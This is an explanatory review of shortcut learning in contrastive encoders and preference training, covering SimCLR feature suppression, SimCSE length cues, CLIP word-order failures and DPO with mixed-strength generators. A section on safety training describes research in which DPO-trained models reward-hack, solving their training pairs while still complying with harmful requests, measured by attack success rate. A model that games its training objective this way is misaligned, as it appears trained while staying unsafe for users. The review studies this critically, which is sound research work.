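### Changing the difficulty of the comparison

Chen and colleagues mainly varied the planted feature, and varied the temperature only as a check. Using more different stamps also made the negatives easier, since fewer of them shared the anchor's stamp, but this was a side effect. Robinson and colleagues kept the pictures the same and varied the difficulty directly.

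Robinson and colleagues' main dataset, Trifeature, contains 100,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each picture has one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and every combination appears 100 times. They trained SimCLR encoders on these pictures without the usual colour distortion, so colour remained available as a shortcut. Their second dataset, STL-digits, resembles DigitOnImageNet, with copies of a handwritten digit on photographs from ten object classes.

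They controlled difficulty in two ways. One was the temperature, which puts more emphasis on the most similar negatives when it is low. The other came from Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), who propose a way to favour hard negatives in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. Instead of drawing negatives purely at random, their method draws each one with a probability proportional to

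exp(β × f(x)·f(x⁻)) × p(x⁻)

Here p(x⁻) is the ordinary chance of drawing the negative x⁻. The product f(x)·f(x⁻) measures how closely the negative's vector matches the anchor's, and β sets how strongly the method favours close matches. When β is 0, similarity makes no difference. If one negative's product is 2 higher than another's, it counts about 7.4 times as much when β is 1 and about 55 times as much when β is 2.

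The method keeps the ordinary batch and gives its negatives different weights in the loss, which takes two extra lines of code. The weights change as the encoder learns, so a negative counts less once it becomes easy.

On Trifeature, encoders trained with easy comparisons (a high temperature or a low β) represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Hard comparisons did the reverse. No setting of temperature or β avoided this trade-off. The encoders always represented texture better than shape.

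On STL-digits, too, harder comparisons improved object recognition and worsened digit recognition. When the comparisons were too easy, the encoder's vectors were worse for recognising objects after training than before it. Robinson and colleagues trained only one encoder per setting on this dataset, though they found its results more stable than Trifeature's.

Trifeature has only ten colours, too few for Robinson and colleagues' proof about suppression to apply. An encoder can evidently favour an easy feature even when the proof's conditions don't hold.

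### A lower loss with worse features

Robinson and colleagues then compared InfoNCE loss with readout errors across 33 Trifeature encoders. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven STL-digits encoders, those with a lower loss tended to have fewer errors on digits but more on objects. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore get the one that had learned least about the objects.

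The correlation partly restates the trade-off between colour and shape. It comes from the same encoders as the difficulty experiments, and these encoders had been trained with different settings. To compare them fairly, Robinson and colleagues recalculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5. Encoders trained with ordinary sampling at that temperature had minimised this loss, while those trained on harder comparisons had minimised a different one. The correlation doesn't show that further training on one fixed task would make an encoder worse at representing shape.

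The loss is a poor guide to what an encoder has learned, and so is any single benchmark. In the earlier paper, Robinson and colleagues found that hard negatives raised accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 percentage points on STL10, a set of object photographs, and by 3 points on CIFAR100. On STL10, training with hard negatives matched SimCLR's 400-pass accuracy after only 60 passes through the data. But a test of object recognition would not show that an encoder had become worse at representing colour.

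Accuracy also did not keep rising with β. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to negatives from the anchor's own class, which become more common among the hardest negatives. When they used labels to choose true positives and to correct for these same-class negatives, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. The Trifeature results show a separate problem: an encoder can lose colour information even if every hard negative is valid.

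### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification (IFM) to escape the trade-off. They wanted to weaken whatever features the encoder was already using so that it would have to find others. Because those features are difficult to edit out of a photograph, IFM edits the encoder's output vectors instead.

The encoder first turns the anchor, the positive and the negatives into vectors as usual. IFM then looks for the small changes to the positive and negative vectors that would raise the loss most. The gradient gives a simple answer, which is to move every negative towards the anchor and the positive away from it. If each move has length ε, it raises every negative's similarity by ε and lowers the positive's by ε. The modified loss is therefore

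loss = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + exp((s₁ + ε)/τ) + … + exp((sₘ + ε)/τ) ) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the ordinary InfoNCE loss. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so it still rewards the encoder for keeping the features it already has. The calculation adds no noticeable computational overhead.

In a comparison that the encoder has already solved, the positive might have a similarity of 0.9 and the only negative 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the encoder gives the negative a probability of 0.03%, so it learns almost nothing more from the comparison. The modified loss, with an ε of 0.1, changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the negative's probability to 0.25%. Its gradient on this comparison is therefore about seven times as large as that of the ordinary loss.

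When ε is the same for every item, IFM requires a wider gap between the positive and all the negatives, without changing how much the negatives count relative to one another. A low temperature or a high β gives more weight to negatives that match the anchor on the encoder's current features, which makes those features less useful for telling the positive from the negatives. This difference may explain why IFM can strengthen shape features without weakening colour features.

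Robinson and colleagues interpreted the changes by finding the real photograph closest to each modified vector. For a positive showing a car, the closest photograph at an ε of 0.1 showed a different car in a similar pose and colour. At 0.2 the pose and colour changed, and at 1 the type of vehicle changed too.

On Trifeature, IFM improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. On STL-digits, it slightly improved object recognition without harming digit recognition. The gains on ordinary photographs were small. The table compares MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, with and without IFM, using the best ε for each dataset.

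| Dataset | MoCo-v2 | MoCo-v2 with IFM |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet100 | 80.4% | 81.1% |

The largest gain came from chest scans of patients in a study of lung disease. The vectors could predict 61.5% of the variation in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 56.6%. Predictions of patients' breathlessness barely changed.

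Robinson and colleagues note that IFM is poorly suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts. It also does not directly show which features it has weakened, so a developer still needs separate tests to find out what the encoder has learned.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat feature suppression as unsolved. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on Robinson and colleagues' proofs and proposes a remedy based on a more flexible way of matching sets of vectors. Wu and colleagues propose training the encoder to make differences between images large compared with differences between two versions of the same image.

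Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated points with 18 coordinates. Two coordinates determined a point's class, and the other 16 were random noise. The alterations changed the noise only a little, so the noise could identify individual points much as the bits in RandBit identify images. A classifier that used SimCLR's vectors reached 58.0% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while Wu and colleagues' method reached 85.3%. These figures come from a single run.

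Their medical evidence is more limited. They used both methods to prepare encoders for diagnosing a type of leukaemia, and accuracy was 75.0% with their method and 66.7% with SimCLR. The test group had only 24 patients, so the difference is two patients.

Harder data are not always better. In *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) blended some CIFAR-10 photographs together into pictures that fell between classes. SimCLR did worse when the training data included these pictures, and better when the researchers removed them, even though this left less data. Removing selected examples from four ordinary image datasets gave similar or better results.

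Zhang and colleagues argue that a picture on the border between cats and dogs can pull the two classes together when there are no labels to separate them. They distinguish such difficult examples, which lie near the border between classes, from hard negatives, which are hard only relative to a particular anchor. Their results don't contradict Robinson and colleagues', because Zhang's group measured overall class accuracy and did not test whether the encoder gained one feature while losing another.

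*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) is the closest test of the idea on an ordinary training corpus. It studied an encoder that matches audio clips with text. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%.

Further training on 7,442 clips, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%. Many of these clips shared the same words, so the encoder had to use tone of voice to tell them apart. Tonmoy then tried a larger set of 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotions or sounds such as laughter. After the same number of passes through the data, emotion accuracy had not improved. A caption might mention a man yelling near some ducks, and the encoder could match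 it to the clip from the sound of the ducks alone.

In a further experiment, Tonmoy kept the larger set of clips and changed only the comparisons. Putting clips with similar captions in the same batch made the negatives more alike but did not help, presumably because small differences between the captions were still enough to identify the correct match. Replacing the captions with 16 standard descriptions, such as speech in an angry tone, raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%, a small trade-off like the one in Trifeature.

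However, the new captions removed the details about ducks and trains and also gave every clip a clean emotion label. Tonmoy acknowledges that one could call this ordinary classification, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The gain was also much smaller on recordings of improvised speech, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.3%.

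## Sentence length and wording as shortcuts in text and caption encoders

Sentence encoders can pick up a shortcut that nobody planted, unlike the shortcuts in the image experiments, which researchers added to the pictures. In SimCSE, a popular training method, the positive is always exactly as long as the anchor, while most negatives are longer or shorter.

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT and passes each sentence through it twice. On each pass, dropout randomly switches off about a tenth of the network's internal values, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. These vectors form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch supply the negatives for an InfoNCE loss.

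Researchers usually test such encoders on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity of meaning. The score is Spearman's correlation between the encoder's ranking of the pairs and the human ranking, multiplied by 100, so identical rankings score 100. SimCSE averaged 76.3 on seven of these test sets, 4.2 points above the previous best method of its kind.

Using exact copies was a reasonable choice, because small edits can change what a sentence means. Deleting "not", for example, can reverse it. On the development set of STS-B, one of the seven benchmarks, SimCSE scored 82.5 with exact copies. The score fell to 77.8 when Gao and colleagues made the positive by cropping a tenth of the sentence, and to 75.9 when they deleted a single word.

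### Why length helps to find the positive

*ESimCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out a problem with using exact copies as positives. BERT encodes each word's position, so the output of an encoder built on it can reflect sentence length. A copy has the same length as the original, so length helps to separate the positive from the negatives.

This shortcut depends on both the positives and the negatives. Length would not help an encoder tell them apart if the negatives were all as long as the anchor, or if the positives varied in length as much as the negatives do.

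However, the encoder can't solve the task by length alone. SimCSE's usual batch of 64 gives each sentence 63 negatives. If sentence lengths were spread evenly over 30 values, about two of those negatives would be as long as the anchor, and the encoder would need another feature to rule them out. The copies also share the same words in the same order, so the encoder has many other superficial features it could use. In *A Sentence is Worth 128 Pseudo Tokens*, Tan, Shao and colleagues (2022) worry about grammatical structure as well as length. SimCSE never trains on a positive pair like "I caught a caterpillar" and "A caterpillar was caught by me", which differ in both.

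### Does the encoder overrate sentences of similar length?

Wu and colleagues tested the published SimCSE model on sentence pairs, splitting each test set by whether the two sentences' lengths differed by three or less. On a 100-point scale, the model overestimated similarity by an average of 18.18 points for the pairs closer in length and 16.34 points for the rest.

The remedy, ESimCSE, repeats a random number of tokens (words or parts of words) in one of the two copies, as in "I like like this apple because it looks so so fresh". At the best setting, a 25-token sentence could gain between zero and eight tokens. ESimCSE also keeps vectors from earlier batches in a queue and uses them as extra negatives. With both changes, the average correlation rose from 76.25 to 78.27 and the gap shrank to 0.71.

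The table gives the gap for each test set. A positive number means that the encoder overestimated similarity more when the lengths were close.

| Test set | SimCSE | ESimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| STS12 | +0.36 | −0.96 |
| STS13 | +7.07 | +4.83 |
| STS14 | +7.63 | +6.99 |
| STS15 | +0.24 | −1.81 |
| STS16 | −4.83 | −5.39 |
| STS-B | +0.79 | −0.59 |
| SICK-R | +1.67 | +1.91 |
| Average | +1.84 | +0.71 |

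These figures are weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Two test sets account for most of SimCSE's gap, and on STS16 the gap has the opposite sign. ESimCSE's average is lower partly because three small positive gaps became negative. The average absolute gap is 3.2 points for both encoders.

The two groups may differ in how many unrelated pairs they contain, as well as in length. An encoder that gives unrelated sentences a similarity well above zero will overrate those pairs the most, so a group with more of them will show a larger error. Wu and colleagues don't adjust for this.

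### Other explanations for the higher scores

The improvement in correlation doesn't prove that SimCSE used sentence length as a shortcut either. On the STS-B development set, word repetition alone raised SimCSE's score by 1.64 points. The queue of extra negatives alone raised it by 1.53, even though it leaves every positive the same length as its anchor.

Some of the gain may be due to chance. In *MCSE* (2022), repeated runs of SimCSE averaged 74.9, plus or minus 1.1, compared with the published 76.3. Wu and colleagues' own results also vary. ESimCSE scored 83.03, 84.85 and 82.66 with queues of 2, 2.5 and 3 batches, and it is hard to see why half a batch should matter that much. The gains on three other language models ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 points.

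Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by grouping sentences of similar length into the same batch. This barely helped, with scores ranging from 81.92 to 83.00, against 82.45 for ordinary SimCSE and 84.09 for word repetition. They suggest that such batches limit which sentences the encoder can compare. The groups were also crude. Even the finest division put all sentences of length eight or more together, so the encoder could still tell many of them apart by length.

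Tan and colleagues tested the shortcut more directly by collecting pairs on which length is misleading. They kept similar pairs that differed in length by more than five words and dissimilar pairs that differed by fewer than two. SimCSE's average score over five test sets was 71.1 on these pairs, compared with 76.9 on the full sets. The drop was under 2 points on STS12 but more than 10 on STS15.

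Their encoder, PT-BERT, maps every sentence onto a sequence of 128 artificial tokens during training, so all sentences have the same length at that stage. It scored 74.4 on the misleading pairs, 3.4 points more than SimCSE, but its lead on the full sets was only 1.6 points. This is consistent with PT-BERT relying less on length. However, PT-BERT also scored about 4 points lower on the misleading pairs than on the full sets, which suggests that those pairs are harder for other reasons too. For example, two sentences with the same meaning but very different lengths usually also differ in wording.

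The number of artificial tokens also affected the results. PT-BERT averaged 77.7 with 128 tokens, but 75.9 with 64 and 75.6 with 256, both below SimCSE. Any fixed number makes the lengths equal, so equal length can't be the whole reason for the best result.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues changed only the length at which SimCSE cuts off training sentences. The usual limit is 32 tokens, which makes all longer sentences equally long. Raising it to 64 lowered the average score from 76.25 to 75.20, and raising it to 128 gave 75.29. They argue that a higher limit lets the lengths of negatives vary more, so the encoder relies more on length. But the drop is about as large as the variation between runs in *MCSE*, and longer training sentences may affect the encoder in other ways.

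The two groups disagree about word repetition itself. When Tan and colleagues added it to an encoder that already used a queue, the average score fell slightly, from 75.46 to 75.08.

Chanchani and Huang (2023), in *Composition-contrastive Learning for Sentence Embeddings*, plotted SimCSE's vectors in two dimensions and found several clusters of short sentences. Their method encodes the two halves of a sentence separately and averages the vectors to make the positive, so the encoder no longer receives two inputs of equal length. With this method, the short sentences were more scattered and the average correlation rose to 78.18. The plot shows that SimCSE's vectors reflect length, but not whether contrastive training added that information or it was already in BERT.

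Sentence length is probably a real but weak shortcut for SimCSE. The changes to sentence length move the correlation by a point or two, whereas a large digit could make an image encoder ignore a small digit almost completely. One likely reason is that SimCSE, like many reward models, starts from a trained language model, while those image encoders learned everything from the contrastive task.

### Captions as bags of words

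Random negatives also differ from the anchor in subject and vocabulary. This matters for CLIP, a widely used model whose image and text encoders are trained together. The anchor is an image, the positive is its caption, and the negatives are the captions of other images in the batch (training also runs in the other direction, from captions to images). If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, CLIP can match it to the image without encoding that the horse is eating the grass rather than the reverse.

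Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether several such models can distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order. Each model had to match a picture to one of two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, a model similar to CLIP, gave the second caption a probability of 81%. CLIP was not far above chance at matching objects to their relations or properties.

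Standard tests had not revealed that models can ignore word order, because the tests only involve matching images with ordinary captions. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in all the captions, most models did nearly as well as before. Ordinary collections of captions seldom include two with the same words in a different order, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues call ignoring word order a valid shortcut. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the problem arises when images are compared with text, but not when images are compared with images or text with text.

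Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further with hard negatives to produce NegCLIP. For each caption, they made a false one by swapping two of its parts. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become a caption in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. They also added images that closely resembled those in the batch.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
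|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Properties of objects | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP lost little on ordinary image classification and caption matching. The false captions in the tests came from the same kinds of swaps and shuffles as those in training, so the results are a less clear success for hard negatives than they appear.

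### Negatives that give themselves away

A caption that says grass is eating a horse can be rejected without looking at the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this problem in all the tests of this kind that they examined. They used two models that are given only the text, one to rate how plausible a sentence is and the other to rate its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, choosing the caption with the higher rating beat all 17 versions of CLIP they tried.

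False captions generated by rules are easy to spot, because the rules produce implausible scenes, such as olives and grapes "inside a plate", and strings of words that aren't sentences. Some rules add "no" or "not", so a model can reject any caption with a negation. These negatives are hard for an encoder that ignores word order, but noticing bad grammar makes them easy to reject, so training on them may teach an encoder to recognise damaged sentences.

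To build a better test, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible false captions, then checked by hand that each was false for its picture. Finally, they balanced the remaining cues. For example, if the true caption were more plausible than the false one by a certain amount in 300 pairs, and less plausible by the same amount in 100, they would keep those 100 pairs and a random 100 of the 300, so that plausibility no longer indicates the answer. They balanced plausibility and grammar together and left out negation, whose keywords they could not disguise. The resulting test has 7,512 examples.

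Training with hard negatives brought only limited gains on this test, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that earlier improvements were "hugely overestimated". Their balancing removes only the cues that the two text models can detect, so other traces of ChatGPT's writing may remain.

Chanchani and Huang make a similar complaint about SNCSE, the best sentence encoder in their comparison, which used negated sentences as hard negatives. They argue that it exploits biases in the test sets.

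In training like NegCLIP's, the original caption is always right and the edited one is always wrong, so an encoder could also learn to reject edits whatever they mean. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tests this with hard positives, which are captions reworded without a change in meaning. Adding them to the evaluation lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9% and that of versions trained on hard negatives by up to 38.7%, while people scored 99%. Training on both hard positives and hard negatives improved results on both kinds of test.

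In SimCSE, every positive has the same length as its anchor, and in NegCLIP, every positive is an unedited caption. Harder negatives remove one difference between positives and negatives but can add another. The same risk arises when developers edit answers to make preference pairs.

### Hard positives and hard negatives compared

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, measured the effects of hard positives and hard negatives separately. They wanted an encoder for online political discussions that would place an opinion close to statements its writer would agree with. Ordinary encoders tend to place it close to statements with similar wording, even when those statements take the opposite side.

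The main test uses 11 sets of real opinions and votes. Each question includes something a participant wrote, a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower. The encoder is correct if it gives the higher-rated statement the greater similarity to the participant's text, so guessing would score 50%. A second test uses 875 artificial triplets in which the wrong answer (the negative) is worded more like the anchor text than the right answer (the positive) is. One anchor says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The negative changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", while the positive makes the anchor's point in new words. BGE-large, a widely used encoder, scored 59.2% on the real opinions but only 6.3% on the artificial triplets.

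Blair and colleagues trained a different encoder, sentence-T5-XL, on synthetic triplets, using the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of scores. For each of 2,000 anchors, GPT-4o wrote an easy and a hard version of both the positive and the negative, so the researchers could vary the difficulty of the positives or the negatives separately. Easy positives and hard negatives reuse the anchor's wording, while hard positives and easy negatives use new wording. In the table, overlap is the number of words a text shares with the anchor divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

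| Training triplets | Overlap of positive | Overlap of negative | Real opinions | Artificial triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positive, easy negative | 0.91 | 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Hard positive, easy negative | 0.12 | 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy positive, hard negative | 0.91 | 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard positive, hard negative | 0.12 | 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| No further training | – | – | 65.2% | 48.3% |

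The order of the results fits the theory of the two-input reward model. In the easy triplets, wording points to the right answer, so training can increase the model's reliance on it. With one hard side, the positive and negative are closer in how much they overlap with the anchor, so wording is less useful. With both sides hard, wording points to the wrong answer, and training reduces its weight. A hard negative helped more than a hard positive, but using both worked better than either alone.

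The encoder learned something about opinions even from the easy triplets. Training on them raised its accuracy on the artificial triplets from 48.3% to 71.1%, although it could have solved the training task by wording alone. Accuracy on real opinions fell by 0.9 points, but this may be because Blair and colleagues had chosen the training settings for hard triplets. With settings chosen for a separate collection of easy triplets, accuracy on real opinions was 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for the untrained encoder and 68.6% for their main model, which was trained on hard triplets. Accuracy on the artificial triplets with these settings was 59.3%, compared with 80.0% for the main model.

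The results on real opinions are more reliable than those on the artificial test triplets, because GPT-4o wrote those triplets from the same instructions as the hard training triplets. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on one language model's style, since accuracy on real opinions stayed between 67.6% and 68.3% when Blair and colleagues changed the instructions or used other models to write the hard triplets.

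The encoder also seems to have represented people's opinions before this training. Blair and colleagues left it unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a linear map of its vectors for each set of discussions. This raised accuracy to 77.6% on the real opinions and 81.1% on the artificial triplets, without training on hard triplets. The ordinary similarity score had given too much weight to wording. Feature suppression would have been harder to repair, because reweighting cannot recover a feature that the encoder never learned.

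Training on hard triplets can also overcorrect the encoder. In every triplet, the text that shares more words with the anchor is meant to be the wrong answer, so an encoder could learn to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets.

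## Experiments that pair a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's

A caption's wording can reveal that it was edited, even without the picture, and an answer's style can likewise reveal which generator wrote it. Developers still take every chosen answer from a strong generator and every rejected one from a weak generator. They assume that the stronger generator's answer is better, which saves them from paying for a judge. Several groups have tested this method since 2025, and their results seem to conflict.

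### Safety training with seven pairing rules

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure in *More is Less*. They started with six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, and repeated this with seven different rules for picking the chosen and rejected answers.

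The safety test used 100 harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Each trained model answered all 100, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5, so a lower rate is better.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | The model's own | 0.64 | 0.57 |
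| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best from six small models, by a reward model | Worst from the same six | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Best from eleven models, by a reward model | Worst from the same eleven | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | Rejected answer in the original dataset | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Best of the model's own, by a reward model | Worst of the model's own | 0.16 | 0.14 |

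For all six models, the three rules that always rejected the model's own answer gave the three highest attack success rates, and pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the lowest. Results were similar with harmful prompts from a different dataset.

The choice of rule made little difference on general prompts. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and common sense varied by no more than 2 percentage points between rules.

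### A training loss close to zero

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but it started high and declined slowly when both answers in each pair came from the model itself. Wang and colleagues take the rapid fall as a sign of reward hacking, because the model had almost perfected its training task but still complied with more than half of the harmful requests on average.

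They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. On pairs from a single model, the two sets of scores overlapped much more.

These results fit the theory that a policy stops learning from a pair once it has solved it, but they don't show what the policy had learned. A policy can solve a pair quickly without a shortcut if one answer is plainly better. The classifier may also have detected real differences in safety, since Wang and colleagues don't describe limiting it to surface features.

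Wang and colleagues compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across models and pairing rules, and found that models were safest when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well. Models did badly when it could separate the answers almost perfectly, and somewhat worse than the best when it could barely separate them. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar answers may differ too little in safety, or have inconsistent labels. However, each pairing rule changes several things at once, so this comparison can't show that moderate separability made the models safer.

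### Matching length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the feature responsible. They used the pairs in which the dataset's preferred answer beats the model's own and removed one difference at a time.

| Training pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.51 |
| Same average length | 0.49 |
| Formatting cleaned | 0.60 |
| Same relevance score | 0.53 |

On safety prompts, the model's own answers were longer than the dataset's, so the difference in length favoured the dataset's answers. The formatting step removed list symbols, speaker labels and stray markers from the model's answers. To control for relevance, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how well each answer addressed the prompt and kept only pairs with equal ratings.

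None of these changes fixed the failure. With only 100 test requests, chance could easily produce differences of several points, so even the rise to 0.60 is weak evidence that cleaning the format made it worse.

The results are evidence against length, format or relevance as the sole cause, but they don't rule out a surface shortcut. Length can still be a cue when the averages match. If every chosen answer had 100 words, and half the rejected answers had 20 and half had 180, the averages would be equal, but length would identify the chosen answer every time. The researchers never removed all three differences together, so a policy could still combine the ones that remained. They also didn't apply these controls to the GPT-4o pairs, which had shown the near-zero loss.

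### The labelling rule changed too

The three worst rules label answers by their source, so they reject the model's own answer even if it is a sensible refusal. These models had already learned from safety data and probably refused some harmful requests, so DPO would have made those refusals less likely. The other four rules use human labels or a reward model's scores, which can favour a refusal regardless of its source.

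Two comparisons in the table suggest that this matters a great deal. Two rules use the dataset's preferred answers as the chosen ones. The average attack success rate was 0.26 when the rejected answers were the dataset's own, and 0.57 when they were the model's. The chosen answers were the same in both cases, so they can't account for the difference.

The pool of eleven models also included GPT-4o and four other large models. When a reward model picked the best and worst answers from this pool, the average rate was 0.22, much closer to the 0.14 for the model's own answers than to the 0.54 for GPT-4o's answers paired with the model's own. Mixing generators therefore seems to do limited harm if each answer is judged individually.

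Even that limited harm depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder attack success rate, based on whether answers contain stock refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of eleven did at least as well as the model's own answers for all six models, averaging 0.36 against 0.54. GPT-4o's answers paired with the model's own still did worst of these three, at 0.77. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because the phrase-based measure can miss a refusal in unusual words. On both measures, though, judging answers worked better than labelling them by source.

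A cleaner test would use only GPT-4o and the trained model as generators, with a reward model choosing the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues describe such a condition but leave it out of their full table of safety results. That table also has no scores from before DPO, so it does not show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

### Two weak generators can improve a stronger model

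In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could already write something as good as the better one. If so, it should be enough to always label the larger model's answer as preferred, as long as its answers are better on average.

Their main experiment starts from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chatbots. Tülu 3's developers made its preference data by collecting answers from strong models and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced all the answers. In their best version, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer.

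| Preference data | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 |

The model that generated the best chosen answers scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. In a pilot with a different model, supervised fine-tuning on weak models' chosen answers lowered the average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The policy evidently learned something from comparing the answers that it could not learn by imitating the better one.

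Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simple linear classifier. They describe each classifier by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A student that is right 80% of the time has a cosine of 0.81, while teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's. This direction has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 towards the ideal, even though both teachers are worse than the student.

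The teachers' mistakes push the student in other directions, but in a space with many dimensions, random mistakes rarely line up with the student's own. In this example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. The result depends on the mistakes being unrelated, which may not be true of generators that learned from similar data.

### What separated the weak answers

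The gains don't seem to come from a preference for longer answers. In the best dataset, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest generators sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. A few such answers could raise the rejected average even if the typical chosen answer were longer than the typical rejected one. The repetition would also make those rejected answers easy to spot.

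Geng and colleagues also used a length-normalised version of DPO. Ordinary DPO scores an answer by adding up the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 500-token answer gains 5, before scaling. The normalised version divides by the number of tokens, so both gain 0.01. This stops long answers from gaining more just because they have more tokens, but the policy can still learn to write longer answers if the chosen answers are longer.

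When the researchers inspected the pairs, they found that the 3B generator sometimes solved a problem that the 1.5B one got wrong, or gave more detail. On some prompts with short answers, the 3B generator wrote out its reasoning while the 1.5B one gave only the answer. A simple classifier would detect this last difference as a length cue, but writing out the steps can also help a model reach the right answer.

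Labelling by size did no obvious harm. Training on the size-based labels gave an average of 63.4, slightly above the 62.9 from training on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with the size-based ones on 80.5% of pairs. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' worst conditions, neither generator was the model being trained, so none of the rejected answers were its own.

A smaller experiment shows how strongly DPO can amplify a difference in style. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B used an average of 5.9. Geng and colleagues then trained it on 16,384 pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold sections and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, and in one answer the model bolded almost every word. The average was 6.1 when both answers in each training pair had three sections, and 1.1 when the chosen answer had fewer sections than the rejected one.

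In this test the researchers wanted more bold sections, so learning to produce them wasn't a shortcut. But DPO would have the same effect if a developer wanted better explanations and the stronger model happened to use slightly more bold type. The size of a stylistic difference in the data may not reliably predict how much it changes the trained model.

### Wider gaps between generators

Geng and colleagues also paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 possible ways, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score on the 11 tests rose with the gap between the two generators' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The score didn't fall at wider gaps, though it should have if wide gaps mainly taught bad shortcuts.

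Two datasets did lower performance, and both had a small gap between the paired models, with the 72B model's answers preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suggest that both answers were much better than anything the 8B policy would write, so training against the rejected one discouraged good behaviour.

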